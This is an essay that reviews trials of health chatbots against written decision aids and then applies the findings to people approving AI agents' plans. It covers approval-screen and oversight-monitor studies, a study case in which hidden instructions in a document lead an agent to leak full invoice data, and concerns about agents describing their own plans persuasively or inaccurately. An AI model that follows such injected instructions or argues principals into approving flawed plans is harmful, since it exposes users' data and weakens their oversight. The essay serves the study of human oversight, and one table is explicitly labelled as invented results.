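| Chatbot, short replies | 0.33 (0.17 to 0.49) | No |

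The written material did at least as well as either chatbot. None of the three increased the number of parents who reported, up to 45 days later, that their child had received the vaccine.

*Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, reports results for 930 parents whose vaccine intentions averaged 28 points at the start. Compared with no message, the written material raised intentions by about 12 points, the default chatbot by about 10 and the short-reply chatbot by about 7. The written material raised intentions significantly more than the short-reply chatbot did (P = .02), but its effect did not differ significantly from the default chatbot's.

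After 45 days the written material still added about 7 points over no message, and neither chatbot had a significant effect. This is fairly weak evidence that a chatbot's effect fades faster. The preprint reports a significant difference at 45 days between the written material and the short-reply chatbot, but not between the written material and the default one, and more than a quarter of the parents had dropped out by then. The results at 15 days also differ between the two versions of the study. In the preprint neither chatbot still had an effect, whereas ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026) reports that in the published version the short-reply chatbot did. Because this result depends so much on the analysis, any effect at 15 days was probably small.

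The comparison was unusually even in time and length. Parents in all three groups had to spend at least three minutes on the material or chatbot they were given. The official material was 589 to 680 words long, and the chatbots wrote 623 words on average, while the parents typed 67. The chatbots had the advantage of instructions that included each parent's main reason for hesitating. Addressing that reason worked no better than a page covering the usual ones, which fits the poor results for tailoring in earlier reviews.

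The three-minute minimum probably helped the written material, since people at home can put a leaflet down after ten seconds. Asked whether all hesitant parents would read for that long, Neil Sehgal answered "Maybe, maybe not" in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026). Parents chose to spend 70 seconds longer with the default chatbot than with the written material, so a chatbot might hold people's attention better outside a trial. But people have to open it first, and about half the men in the largest prostate trial never opened the website.

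An earlier trial, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, had a more favorable result. Xu and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, raised parents' intention to vaccinate by about 4 points more than a brochure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did. However, Sehgal and colleagues point out that parents had to spend only one minute with the brochure, while the chatbot conversations averaged 12 minutes. The extra time alone might explain the difference.

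### A conversation against a single message

A chatbot differs from a leaflet in its wording and content as well as in being interactive. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, came closer to isolating interactivity by giving two groups text from the same model, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. They analyzed 915 US adults aged 45 to 75 who had never had colorectal cancer screening and who got one of four things:

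- a short story unrelated to screening;
- a summary for patients from the medical journal JAMA;
- a single message that GPT-4.1 wrote for someone of their age and gender;
- a conversation with a GPT-4.1 chatbot, also tailored to age and gender, whose instructions were to use motivational interviewing, a counseling style that helps people put their own reasons for change into words.

Everyone had to spend at least three minutes on their assigned material. Compared with the story, the chatbot raised intention to take a stool test within a year by 13.8 points, the single message by 12.9 and the JAMA summary by 7.5. For colonoscopy, neither kind of AI text did better than the JAMA summary. People spent three minutes longer with the chatbot than with the single message, with no detectable benefit.

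The conversation may still have made a small difference. To show that two treatments are equivalent, researchers set a margin for differences too small to matter and check that the whole confidence interval falls inside it. For stool tests, the margin was 4.3 points either way, and the 90% interval for the chatbot's advantage ran from -3.1 to 4.8. For colonoscopy, the margin was 3.4 points and the interval ran from -4.5 to 1.9. Both intervals extend slightly beyond their margins, so the trial didn't establish equivalence for either test. The chatbot might be a little better for stool tests and a little worse for colonoscopy, but a ten-point advantage is very unlikely for either. Sehgal and colleagues added this analysis after seeing the data, and they had stopped recruiting short of their target of 1,096 because they ran out of eligible people.

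Another difference is that people in the chatbot group knew they were talking to an AI, while readers of the single message did not know who had written it. If some people discount advice from an AI, the comparison would have understated the chatbot's benefit.

About 65% of the chatbot's turns taught facts, and only about 1% invited the user to consider another perspective. It wrote 1,226 words on average, and users wrote 88. Much of the conversation was closer to a leaflet than to motivational interviewing, and a chatbot that let users say more might do better.

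### Persuasion and informed choice

Both trials measured how far people moved toward the option the researchers hoped they would choose, not whether they understood the vaccine or the screening tests. The HPV chatbots had explicit instructions to persuade. Persuasion is a reasonable aim for a vaccine that health agencies recommend, but a chatbot with those instructions would fail the IPDAS standards for decision aids, however well it performed.

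Intention to take a test can rise while informed choice falls. Suppose 100 people all know the facts about a test, 50 are in favor of taking it and 50 are against, and each intends to act accordingly. All 100 are making an informed choice. A chatbot then persuades ten of the opponents to say they will take the test, without changing their attitude to it. Intention rises from 50% to 60%, and informed choice falls from 100% to 90%.

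If the chatbot also changed those ten people's attitudes, for instance by making them feel guilty about their families, the measured rate of informed choice would return to 100%. The usual measure would not detect the pressure, because it does not test how people came to hold their attitudes. Researchers therefore need to read what a chatbot wrote, as well as test its users, to find out whether it informs people.

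In the colorectal trial, GPT-4.1 rated the persuasion tactics in the single messages from 0 to 3. Social pressure, such as references to family responsibility and to what other people do, averaged 2.06, while factual information averaged 1.41. Details about cost or insurance were rare. The social pressure could be why the messages beat the JAMA summary on stool tests. Appealing to a reader's family responsibility may lead him to a good decision about testing without teaching him anything about the test.

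The HPV preprint contains a similar hint. Parents were more willing to vaccinate when their chatbot had referred more to trusted experts or to protecting the community, and less willing when it had given more evidence or said more about safety. The most likely explanation is that worried parents steered the conversation toward safety, as Sehgal and colleagues acknowledge. But if the pattern were causal, adjusting a chatbot to maximize intention to vaccinate would lead it to give people less evidence.

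The chatbots at least seem to have been accurate, since clinicians checked 50 replies in each trial and found no errors. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6% per reply, and the chance of an error somewhere in a conversation could be higher because a conversation contains several replies. A chatbot can also give a one-sided account using only true statements.

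### Chatbots and apps against decision aids

A trial in Guangzhou, China, directly compared a chatbot with a booklet for patients considering cataract surgery. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Effectiveness of an Interactive Consulting System to Enhance Patients' Decision-making* explains that people with early or moderate cataracts can choose whether and when to have surgery, and that booklets can't answer questions patients raise. Researchers at Sun Yat-sen University enrolled 492 patients aged 50 to 80. One group used a chatbot on a phone or tablet, which ran on a large language model that the registry entry doesn't specify. The chatbot prompted patients to weigh the options and express their preferences. The other group got a decision aid booklet with general information, figures on the outcomes of surgery and a values exercise.

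Syfrah (2020), a website that republishes registry entries, lists the main outcome as informed choice two weeks later, with 12 questions to test knowledge. With about 246 patients per group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 13 percentage points if half of the booklet group made an informed choice. The trial was big enough to detect a large benefit but could miss a modest one, such as the Italian breast screening website's 7 points.

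The trial finished in August 2023, but the researchers do not appear to have published the results. The reason may be unrelated to what they found, but trials with disappointing results are more likely to stay unpublished, so the published trials may make chatbots look better than they are. A sister trial, also listed by Syfrah, was to compare a chatbot with senior ophthalmologists in 660 patients, and its status is unknown. A newer trial, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Effectiveness of a large language model based educational tool*, has 70 participants who are choosing an artificial lens for cataract surgery, but it adds an AI tool to standard care, so it won't show whether the tool is better than a booklet.

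Su, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive decision aid on therapy decision making*, compared an interactive app with a paper decision aid among 70 patients with advanced kidney disease who were choosing a treatment to replace their kidney function. Patients used one or the other for four weeks. The app group improved significantly more in knowledge, confidence about making the decision and how prepared they felt, and its reductions in decisional conflict and regret lasted.

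This is one of the few results favoring an interactive aid over a paper one, but the evidence is weak. Su and colleagues call the study an exploratory pilot, and their abstract describes two groups without mentioning randomization. The app group was nearly seven years older on average (66 against 60), so the groups may have differed in other ways too. The abstract doesn't mention AI either, so if the app did help, ordinary interactive features may have been enough.

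### Chatbots against a letter or usual care

The trials with the most striking results compared a chatbot with very little. In Tundealao, Heidt and colleagues' *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* (2026), cancer patients at Rutgers Cancer Institute in New Jersey were deciding whether to have a test for inherited cancer risk. Fifteen got access to Alex, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, a 2023 model, and drew its answers from documents that clinicians had vetted. Fourteen created an account. The other 13 patients in the trial got a letter saying they were eligible for the test and recommending an appointment with a genetic counselor.

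| Outcome | Chatbot | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Decisional conflict, 0 to 100 | 33.4 | 53.3 |
| Decision regret, 0 to 100 | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| Knowledge, 0 to 10 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Had the genetic test | 11 of 15 | 1 of 13 |

The chatbot group felt much better about the decision without knowing more, another case of the gap between feeling informed and being informed. With only 28 patients, neither result is precise. The confidence interval for the difference in conflict is about 3 to 37 points. For knowledge it is about -1.6 to 1.8 questions out of ten, which includes the equivalent of the 12-point gain out of 100 that decision aids produce on average. Even with the chatbot, patients answered only four questions in ten correctly.

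Timing probably explains much of the difference in conflict and regret. The patients filled in these questionnaires six months later, when the 11 who had taken the test through Alex already had their results. Seven results were negative, and four showed variants of uncertain significance, which are gene changes that may or may not matter. Tundealao and colleagues say that both kinds of result were generally reassuring. Most patients in the letter group knew they might be at risk and had done nothing about it. The chatbot could have produced the same gap just by getting patients tested, even if it had taught them nothing.

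Patients using Alex could request a test kit in the chat and have a commercial lab mail it to them, and staff helped with insurance authorization or financial aid. Patients in the letter group had to arrange an appointment themselves, so a letter with a kit enclosed would have been a more informative control. After early feedback, the developers had also changed Alex's wording from asking users whether they wanted testing to stating that testing was "highly recommended". National guidelines do recommend the test for these patients, but a higher rate of testing after such a statement isn't evidence of better decisions.

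The much larger BRIDGE trial also focused on uptake. *Bridging Technology and Pretest Genetic Services* reports that researchers invited 1,554 patients in Utah and New York to use a genetics chatbot and compared them with patients who got enhanced standard care. The trial mainly tested whether equal numbers in both groups went on to use genetic services, and uptake is a poor measure of how well patients understood the choice.

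A Chinese trial of an HPV vaccine chatbot shows that uptake can change without a change in people's views. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou and colleagues, 2025), parents of middle school girls had access to a GPT-4 chatbot for two weeks, while a control group got usual care. Sehgal and colleagues report that parents with the chatbot were almost four times as likely to get their daughters vaccinated or book an appointment. In the chatbot group, 49.1% asked a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of the control group. Yet willingness to vaccinate fell by 3 to 4 points in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

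More than 70% of these parents had been willing from the start, so the chatbot may have worked mainly by getting them to act. In the trial by Sehgal's team, by contrast, intentions rose but vaccinations did not. But the control group in the parents' trial got no extra material, so a leaflet with a phone number on it might have had the same effect as the chatbot.

Other chatbot trials do not involve a choice between options. For example, *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education* (Huang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with traditional health education for people learning to manage their osteoporosis. Even a clear success in that trial would be only indirect evidence about decision aids.

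### Where information gets lost

Being able to ask a chatbot anything helps only if people ask the right questions and use the answers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios about a patient with symptoms, then said which conditions could explain the symptoms and what care the patient needed, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in 2024. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

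Seven doctors set the correct answers. Three wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right kind of care, and four others listed the relevant conditions without knowing what the first three had intended.

The models did well when the researchers gave them the full scenario and the questions directly. With people in between, much of that performance disappeared:

| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
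|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model's replies in conversation with a participant | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

The drop from about 95% to about 69% happened because participants often didn't give the models enough information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers examined, the participant's first message left out important details, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Like real life, the scenarios also included irrelevant details, so participants had to judge which details to pass on. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully reply.

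The models also made mistakes. When two participants described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

An even larger drop, from about 69% to under 35%, came after the model had already given a relevant answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were correct. Picking at random from the model's suggestions would have yielded about 34%, so participants were barely better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones. One participant relied on the impression that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

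The control group was better at naming conditions. Their odds of giving at least one relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that at most 48% of the control group's answers included one. All the groups chose the right kind of care about equally often, with 43% of answers correct overall, although two of the three models did significantly better than that on their own. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The trial therefore comes close to comparing chatbots with written material, and people using the written material did at least as well.

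The participants in this study were not ill, and their task was to work out what was wrong from a written description of symptoms. A patient using a decision aid usually knows the diagnosis and is choosing between options. Real patients would care more about the answer, but they wouldn't have a clear description of their symptoms to copy from. It is hard to guess which of these last two differences matters more.

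Anyone who wants to replace a decision aid with a chatbot should worry about what users fail to tell or ask it. A leaflet about PSA testing covers overdiagnosis for every reader. A man who has never heard of it won't ask about it, and a chatbot that only answers his questions may never bring it up. People can overlook information in a leaflet as well as in a chatbot's answers, but a leaflet's writers can at least test one text on many readers and revise the parts they miss, while every chatbot user sees a different text.

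### Chatbots that lead the conversation

One remedy is to have the chatbot ask the questions. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, tested this at Google with people preparing for a doctor's appointment. Both groups used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. One group got a chatbot with minimal instructions. The other got a guided version that asked about the reason for the visit and the user's medical history, explained what was likely to happen, and suggested questions for the doctor.

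| Outcome | Guided chatbot | Plain chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians judged the preparation comprehensive | 67.2% | 50.6% |
| Clinicians judged it to fit the patient's health context | 98.9% | 90.4% |
| Patient felt prepared | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Patient felt confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |

The model was the same, so the benefit must come from the instructions. In that respect, the trial is a cleaner comparison than any of those between a chatbot and a leaflet. But no group received written material, so a printed list of questions to ask the doctor might have done as well. The clinicians also scored each conversation on the steps that the guided chatbot was built to follow, which favors that chatbot just as a quiz based on a decision aid favors the people who read the aid.

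Randomization doesn't fully protect these results from bias. Of the 5,960 people randomized, only 802 were in the analysis, mainly because most never started. The researchers then removed conversations that were empty, off topic or begun in the wrong part of the app. They kept 46% of the guided conversations and 37% of the plain ones, a difference too large to be chance. If the plain chatbot put off different kinds of people than the guided one did, the remaining groups were no longer comparable. Only about half of the conversations led to a completed survey.

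The patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with the clinicians'. Tan and colleagues interpret this to mean that the two reflect different aspects of quality. Patients may instead be unable to tell whether a chatbot has prepared them well, and nobody tested what they knew.

Chatbot trials date quickly, and none of these used a model released in 2026. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published them in February 2026, when people had already moved on to newer models. More medical knowledge would have changed their results little, because the models they tested could already name a relevant condition 95% of the time, but a model that asked for missing symptoms and made its most important point hard to miss could have changed them a great deal.

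Newer models may do this better, but the usual tests can't confirm it. Bean and colleagues found that a model's scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using it. When they replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and had difficulty with different scenarios.

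## From patients to people approving AI actions

A patient with a decision aid has to choose using an account that better-informed people have prepared. An AI system's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts and whose approval it seeks, is in much the same position.

Suppose the owner of a small furniture shop asks an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks with software tools, to move the firm's accounts to a new bookkeeping system. The agent proposes to export five years of records, match the old expense categories to the new ones, transfer the unpaid invoices, connect the new system to the bank and cancel the old subscription. The owner knows her business well but knows little about bookkeeping software. If she approves a bad plan, she could lose tax records or chase customers for bills they have already paid.

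She could get the plan as a page of text, or in an interactive form with optional detail, questions about the key steps or a chat with the agent. The decision aid trials are an imperfect guide to which is better, because her position differs from a patient's in ways that mostly make her task harder.

### How approving a plan differs from choosing a treatment

Decision aids are supposed to be neutral, but the agent describes its own proposal. If it overlooked something while planning, its description will probably leave that out too, even if nothing in its training favors approval. A developer who trained agents partly on whether users approve would also reward descriptions that win approval. These problems are a reason to expect less from interactive versions in particular, because a quiz written by the agent would test only what the agent had considered, and a chat would give it more chances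 to persuade.

An aid on PSA testing can give death rates from a long trial, but nobody has carried out the owner's plan before. The agent could estimate the chance of failure, but without records of similar moves it would be guessing. More accurate risk perception, one of the clearest benefits of decision aids, therefore carries over poorly to approving AI actions.

The owner has another advantage over a patient considering surgery, because she can try the plan out first. She could run both systems for a month, compare the balances and go back if they differ. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, suggests showing in the request whether the user could undo the action. That might help the owner more than a probability would.

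Many medical choices depend on what the patient cares about, and either option can be reasonable. The owner has preferences too, such as whether a month of overlap is worth paying for. But a plan that cancels the old subscription before anyone has checked the new balances is a mistake whatever she prefers. Decision aid trials test whether patients absorb an accurate account, so they are little evidence of whether people can spot a mistake in one. Low decisional conflict is also a bad sign when the plan is wrong, because a principal who feels unsure might ask someone. The one advantage of having a clear wrong answer is that researchers can plant a mistake and count how many people find it.

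Patients usually see a clinician before treatment, and the clinician can correct a misunderstanding or decline to go ahead. The owner may have an accountant, but an agent that waits for the accountant every time saves her little effort, so her approval may be the last check before the agent acts. A good explanation would therefore help her more than it would help a patient, and a misleading one could do more damage.

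Approval requests can also come many times a day. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described growing less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. Like the men who never opened the PSA website, a principal who clicks "approve" without reading doesn't use the information offered, but the action still goes ahead.

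A ten-minute interactive aid makes sense for a decision about breast surgery, but not for approving the fiftieth file in an afternoon. One way to reduce the number of decisions is to confine the agent to a closed environment where it needs no permission. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a report from Anthropic that this cut the number of prompts in its coding tool by 84%. Another way is to approve a whole plan once. The owner might make one careful decision at the start and another before the agent cancels the old system. These decisions most resemble a patient's, so the rest of the comparison focuses on them.

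### Whether people notice a flawed plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. Each participant worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, three with flawed plans and three with sound ones. Depending on their group, people could edit the plan, check and correct each action as the agent carried it out, do both or do neither. The table shows how many people trusted the plan in the two groups that couldn't edit it, and how often the agent succeeded with no human involvement.

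| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Success without human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 80% to 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% to 89% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% to 97% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | Sound | 94% to 97% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 84% to 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

Averaged over tasks and groups, people trusted flawed plans as often as sound ones (87% of each).

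This is a little harsh on the participants, since two of the flawed plans often worked anyway. The currency plan always failed because it put two transactions in one step, and the agent carries out only one per step. The tutorial explained this rule, but a step with both transactions looks sensible to anyone who has forgotten it. The furniture shop's owner could easily miss a similar technical flaw.

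Letting people edit the plans didn't solve the problem. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Their edits raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but they also damaged plans that had been fine. On the alarm task, success rates were 95% and 89% in the groups that couldn't edit, but 75% and 82% in the groups that could. Across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement consistently improved results. Editing also made people less confident in the plans, but their confidence was no better a guide to which plans were sound.

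Checking the agent's actions as it worked was more useful on one task, a trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success rose from 6% to 23% when people could correct its actions. Approving a plan therefore doesn't guarantee the result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking finished outputs isn't reliable either, so people need to supervise agents while they work.

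The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old. Current agents would make few of these mistakes, which helps the owner. But the mistakes that remain are likely to be less obvious, and a long run of good plans gives her less reason to look for them.

People with relevant skills miss errors too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew Python use a coding agent to do programming tasks. Some of the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks didn't detect. People fixed the error in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

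Beginners fixed 17% of these errors and advanced programmers 57%, but the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same applies to bookkeeping, the owner won't learn to spot bad plans just by using agents often.

She might learn from seeing her mistakes. Participants fixed 28% of errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results, though some of the improvement could be practice. Vigilance seemed to fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. These numbers are small and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, but if the pattern is real, it is a serious problem for anyone whose agent is usually right.

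### Better displays and better questions

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) covers a problem close to the owner's. In its example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into "report.csv". The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient and the tool are both allowed.

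Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four approval screens:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23 seconds |
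| The above, plus the user's restriction and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant events linked to their consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33 seconds |

The last two screens come closest to showing the same content in two formats. After adjustment, the linked version led to 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. With 20 people per screen and no preregistered analysis, this result is promising but only tentative. Moving from a short description to the full log made a much larger difference, at 22.5 points. As with decision aids, giving people the necessary facts seems to matter more than the format.

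These volunteers could at least tell good requests from bad ones, probably because the better screens repeated the user's own restriction, which gave people a standard to judge by. Anyone can see that raw invoice rows aren't "summary totals only", but the owner lacks the knowledge to judge whether the agent has matched 40 expense categories correctly. The volunteers also had more reason to be suspicious than she does, since half of their requests were unsafe.

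The linked screen also didn't rely on the agent's own account of what it had done. A separate monitor recorded the agent's actions, and the screen used those records to show that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89% of 120 violations, and a screen can't warn anyone about a violation that the monitor misses.

A polished display built on the agent's own account can make matters worse. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to check an agent's answers to research questions. One interface showed the usual record of the agent's steps. The other added a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with each item linked to its evidence.

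Accuracy was 73% with the usual record and 77% with the checklist. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The small gain came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected when they had only the usual record. Confidence after accepting a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. The interval for this increase only just excludes zero, as expected with 12 people, but an obvious explanation is that the checklist followed the agent's reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly counted as met got a green check mark.

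Richer displays may simply make people more willing to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people with the simplest display of an AI's advice followed it 68% of the time when it was right and 56% when it was wrong. With the richest display, both figures were about nine points higher, at 77% and 65%.

Asking reviewers questions has better support. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before they could judge the draft, some people answered questions about what the plan assumed, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Combining the two seemed to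 add no benefit and may have done harm.

Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so their opinions were a poor guide to what worked, much as feeling informed was a poor guide to knowledge in the breast cancer trials. The tasks involved writing, where a mistake does less harm than losing tax records, but this is the best evidence that an interactive feature can help people judge an AI's plan.

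A question about assumptions could suit the owner particularly well because she can answer it with information the agent lacks. For example, the agent might assume that every invoice marked "unpaid" in the old system is unpaid. She may remember that several customers paid in cash and nobody updated the records. Her answer would add information, unlike copying numbers into a risk graphic.

### Explanations in conversation

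A chat would let the owner ask about whatever puzzles her, but the most relevant experiment isn't encouraging. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time. One group got the advice without explanation, and the others could explore the reasons for it in a dashboard or a chat.

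| Explanation | Switched to the AI when it was right | Kept their own answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Chat with set questions | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Chat that also used the person's own criteria | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 minutes |
| Free chat with GPT-4 | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 minutes |

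The two middle columns cover only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Every kind of explanation made people less likely to keep their own answer when it was correct. The free chat had the largest effect, significantly larger than the dashboard's, and its users also had a poorer grasp of which facts had influenced the AI. They spent nearly three times as long on the study as people with no explanation, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between any of the groups.

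No group got static text, so the experiment doesn't show that it would have been better. Even the dashboard was interactive, letting people open explanations and change applicant details. He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan. Each person judged only ten applications, so their score for resisting wrong advice rests on very few decisions. The experiment does show that a fluent conversation can raise people's trust in advice without helping them tell when the advice is wrong.

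Owners may not ask many questions. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier work in which explanations and sources made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. It also cites a finding that questions designed to make people reason about an AI's answer helped them spot flawed claims. Both findings favor a system that asks the owner questions over one that waits for her to ask.

### When the AI argues for its proposal

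In the loan experiment, the chat only explained the AI's advice. An agent defending its own plan might also try to persuade the owner to accept it. The best-studied case of AI persuasion is political. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 76,977 UK adults. Most of them talked to a model instructed to change their mind on a political issue, and some read a 200-word message from a model instead.

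Conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than the message, and conversation with GPT-4.5, a larger model from 2025, was 52% more persuasive. The messages moved opinion by about 7 points out of 100 and the conversations by about 10. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The political conversations may have persuaded people more than the written message largely because they contained more content. They lasted nine minutes on average, while the message was only 200 words long. This could explain the apparent conflict with the HPV vaccine trial, where the official written material and the chatbot conversations were about equally long and the written material did at least as well. Hackenburg and colleagues' own analysis also suggests that the amount of content matters, since the number of factual claims a model made explained 44% of the variation in persuasion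 across their experimental conditions.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between single messages and conversations. But it compared eight results for messages with four for conversations, and the results came from different studies. Hackenburg and colleagues' randomized comparison, which found that conversations persuade people more than short messages do, is much stronger evidence.

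For the owner, the drop in accuracy is more worrying. When one version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts and evidence, the most persuasive strategy tested, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making a great many claims rather than the cause of the extra persuasion, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. A lay principal facing 20 confident statements about data formats and tax codes would struggle to pick out the false ones.

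Tailoring had little effect here too. Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point of persuasion on average.

Persuasion can change behavior as well as opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on what people did, including signing a real petition, in experiments with 14,779 UK adults. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, including four world champions. The owner is unlikely to win an argument with such a system by being skeptical.

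These models had instructions to persuade, which an agent explaining a bookkeeping plan normally wouldn't have. People may also be easier to persuade on a political issue than on a decision about their own money. But the results are a good reason to separate the job of explaining a plan from that of getting it approved, for example by having a second system look for weaknesses and write the questions.

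### A trial that would test the transfer

None of these experiments gives lay principals the same account of a plan in a static and an interactive form. Such a trial wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could recruit 400 owners of small businesses with no training in accounting or software, and randomize them to one of two versions of each plan:

- **Static.** A page lists the steps, what each would change, what the plan assumes, what could go wrong and how to undo it.
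- **Interactive.** The same text appears one part at a time. The owner answers a question about each key fact or assumption before going on, and a wrong answer takes her back to the relevant passage.

Accountants and software specialists would write the questions without knowing which plans were flawed, so the questions wouldn't reveal the flaws. A third group could get the text in the same fixed order with only a "next" button. That would show whether the questions themselves helped, which the iCanDecide trial couldn't. A chat should be tested in a separate trial, because it would give each owner different content.

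Each owner would review 20 plans over two weeks, alongside their ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial checking tasks, and an hour in a laboratory can't show what happens when approval becomes routine. Four of the plans would contain a planted flaw. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) similarly assigned different kinds of error at random to the plans that people had to revise.

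The flaws should differ in what it takes to notice them. One plan might send payroll data to a contractor, which the owner has ruled out. Another might cancel the old system before checking the balances. A third might omit that the old provider deletes all records 30 days after cancellation, which owners couldn't learn from either version. If owners approve that plan, they would need a better account of the plan or an outside expert, and changing the format wouldn't help.

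The main outcomes would be the share of flawed plans that owners refuse and the share of sound plans that they refuse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment with people who had no professional software background, likewise measured whether necessary actions went ahead, whether people blocked excessive ones, and how much time they spent. An owner who refuses a plan should also have to point to the faulty step, as in teach-back, because she might refuse a flawed plan for the wrong reason.

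Here are some invented results for 200 owners per group, who together judge 800 flawed and 3,200 sound plans:

| Outcome | Static | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans refused | 320 of 800 (40%) | 440 of 800 (55%) |
| Sound plans refused | 320 of 3,200 (10%) | 640 of 3,200 (20%) |
| Knowledge of the plan, 0 to 100 | 60 | 75 |
| Confidence after approving a flawed plan, 0 to 100 | 70 | 80 |
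| Time per plan | 3 minutes | 7 minutes |

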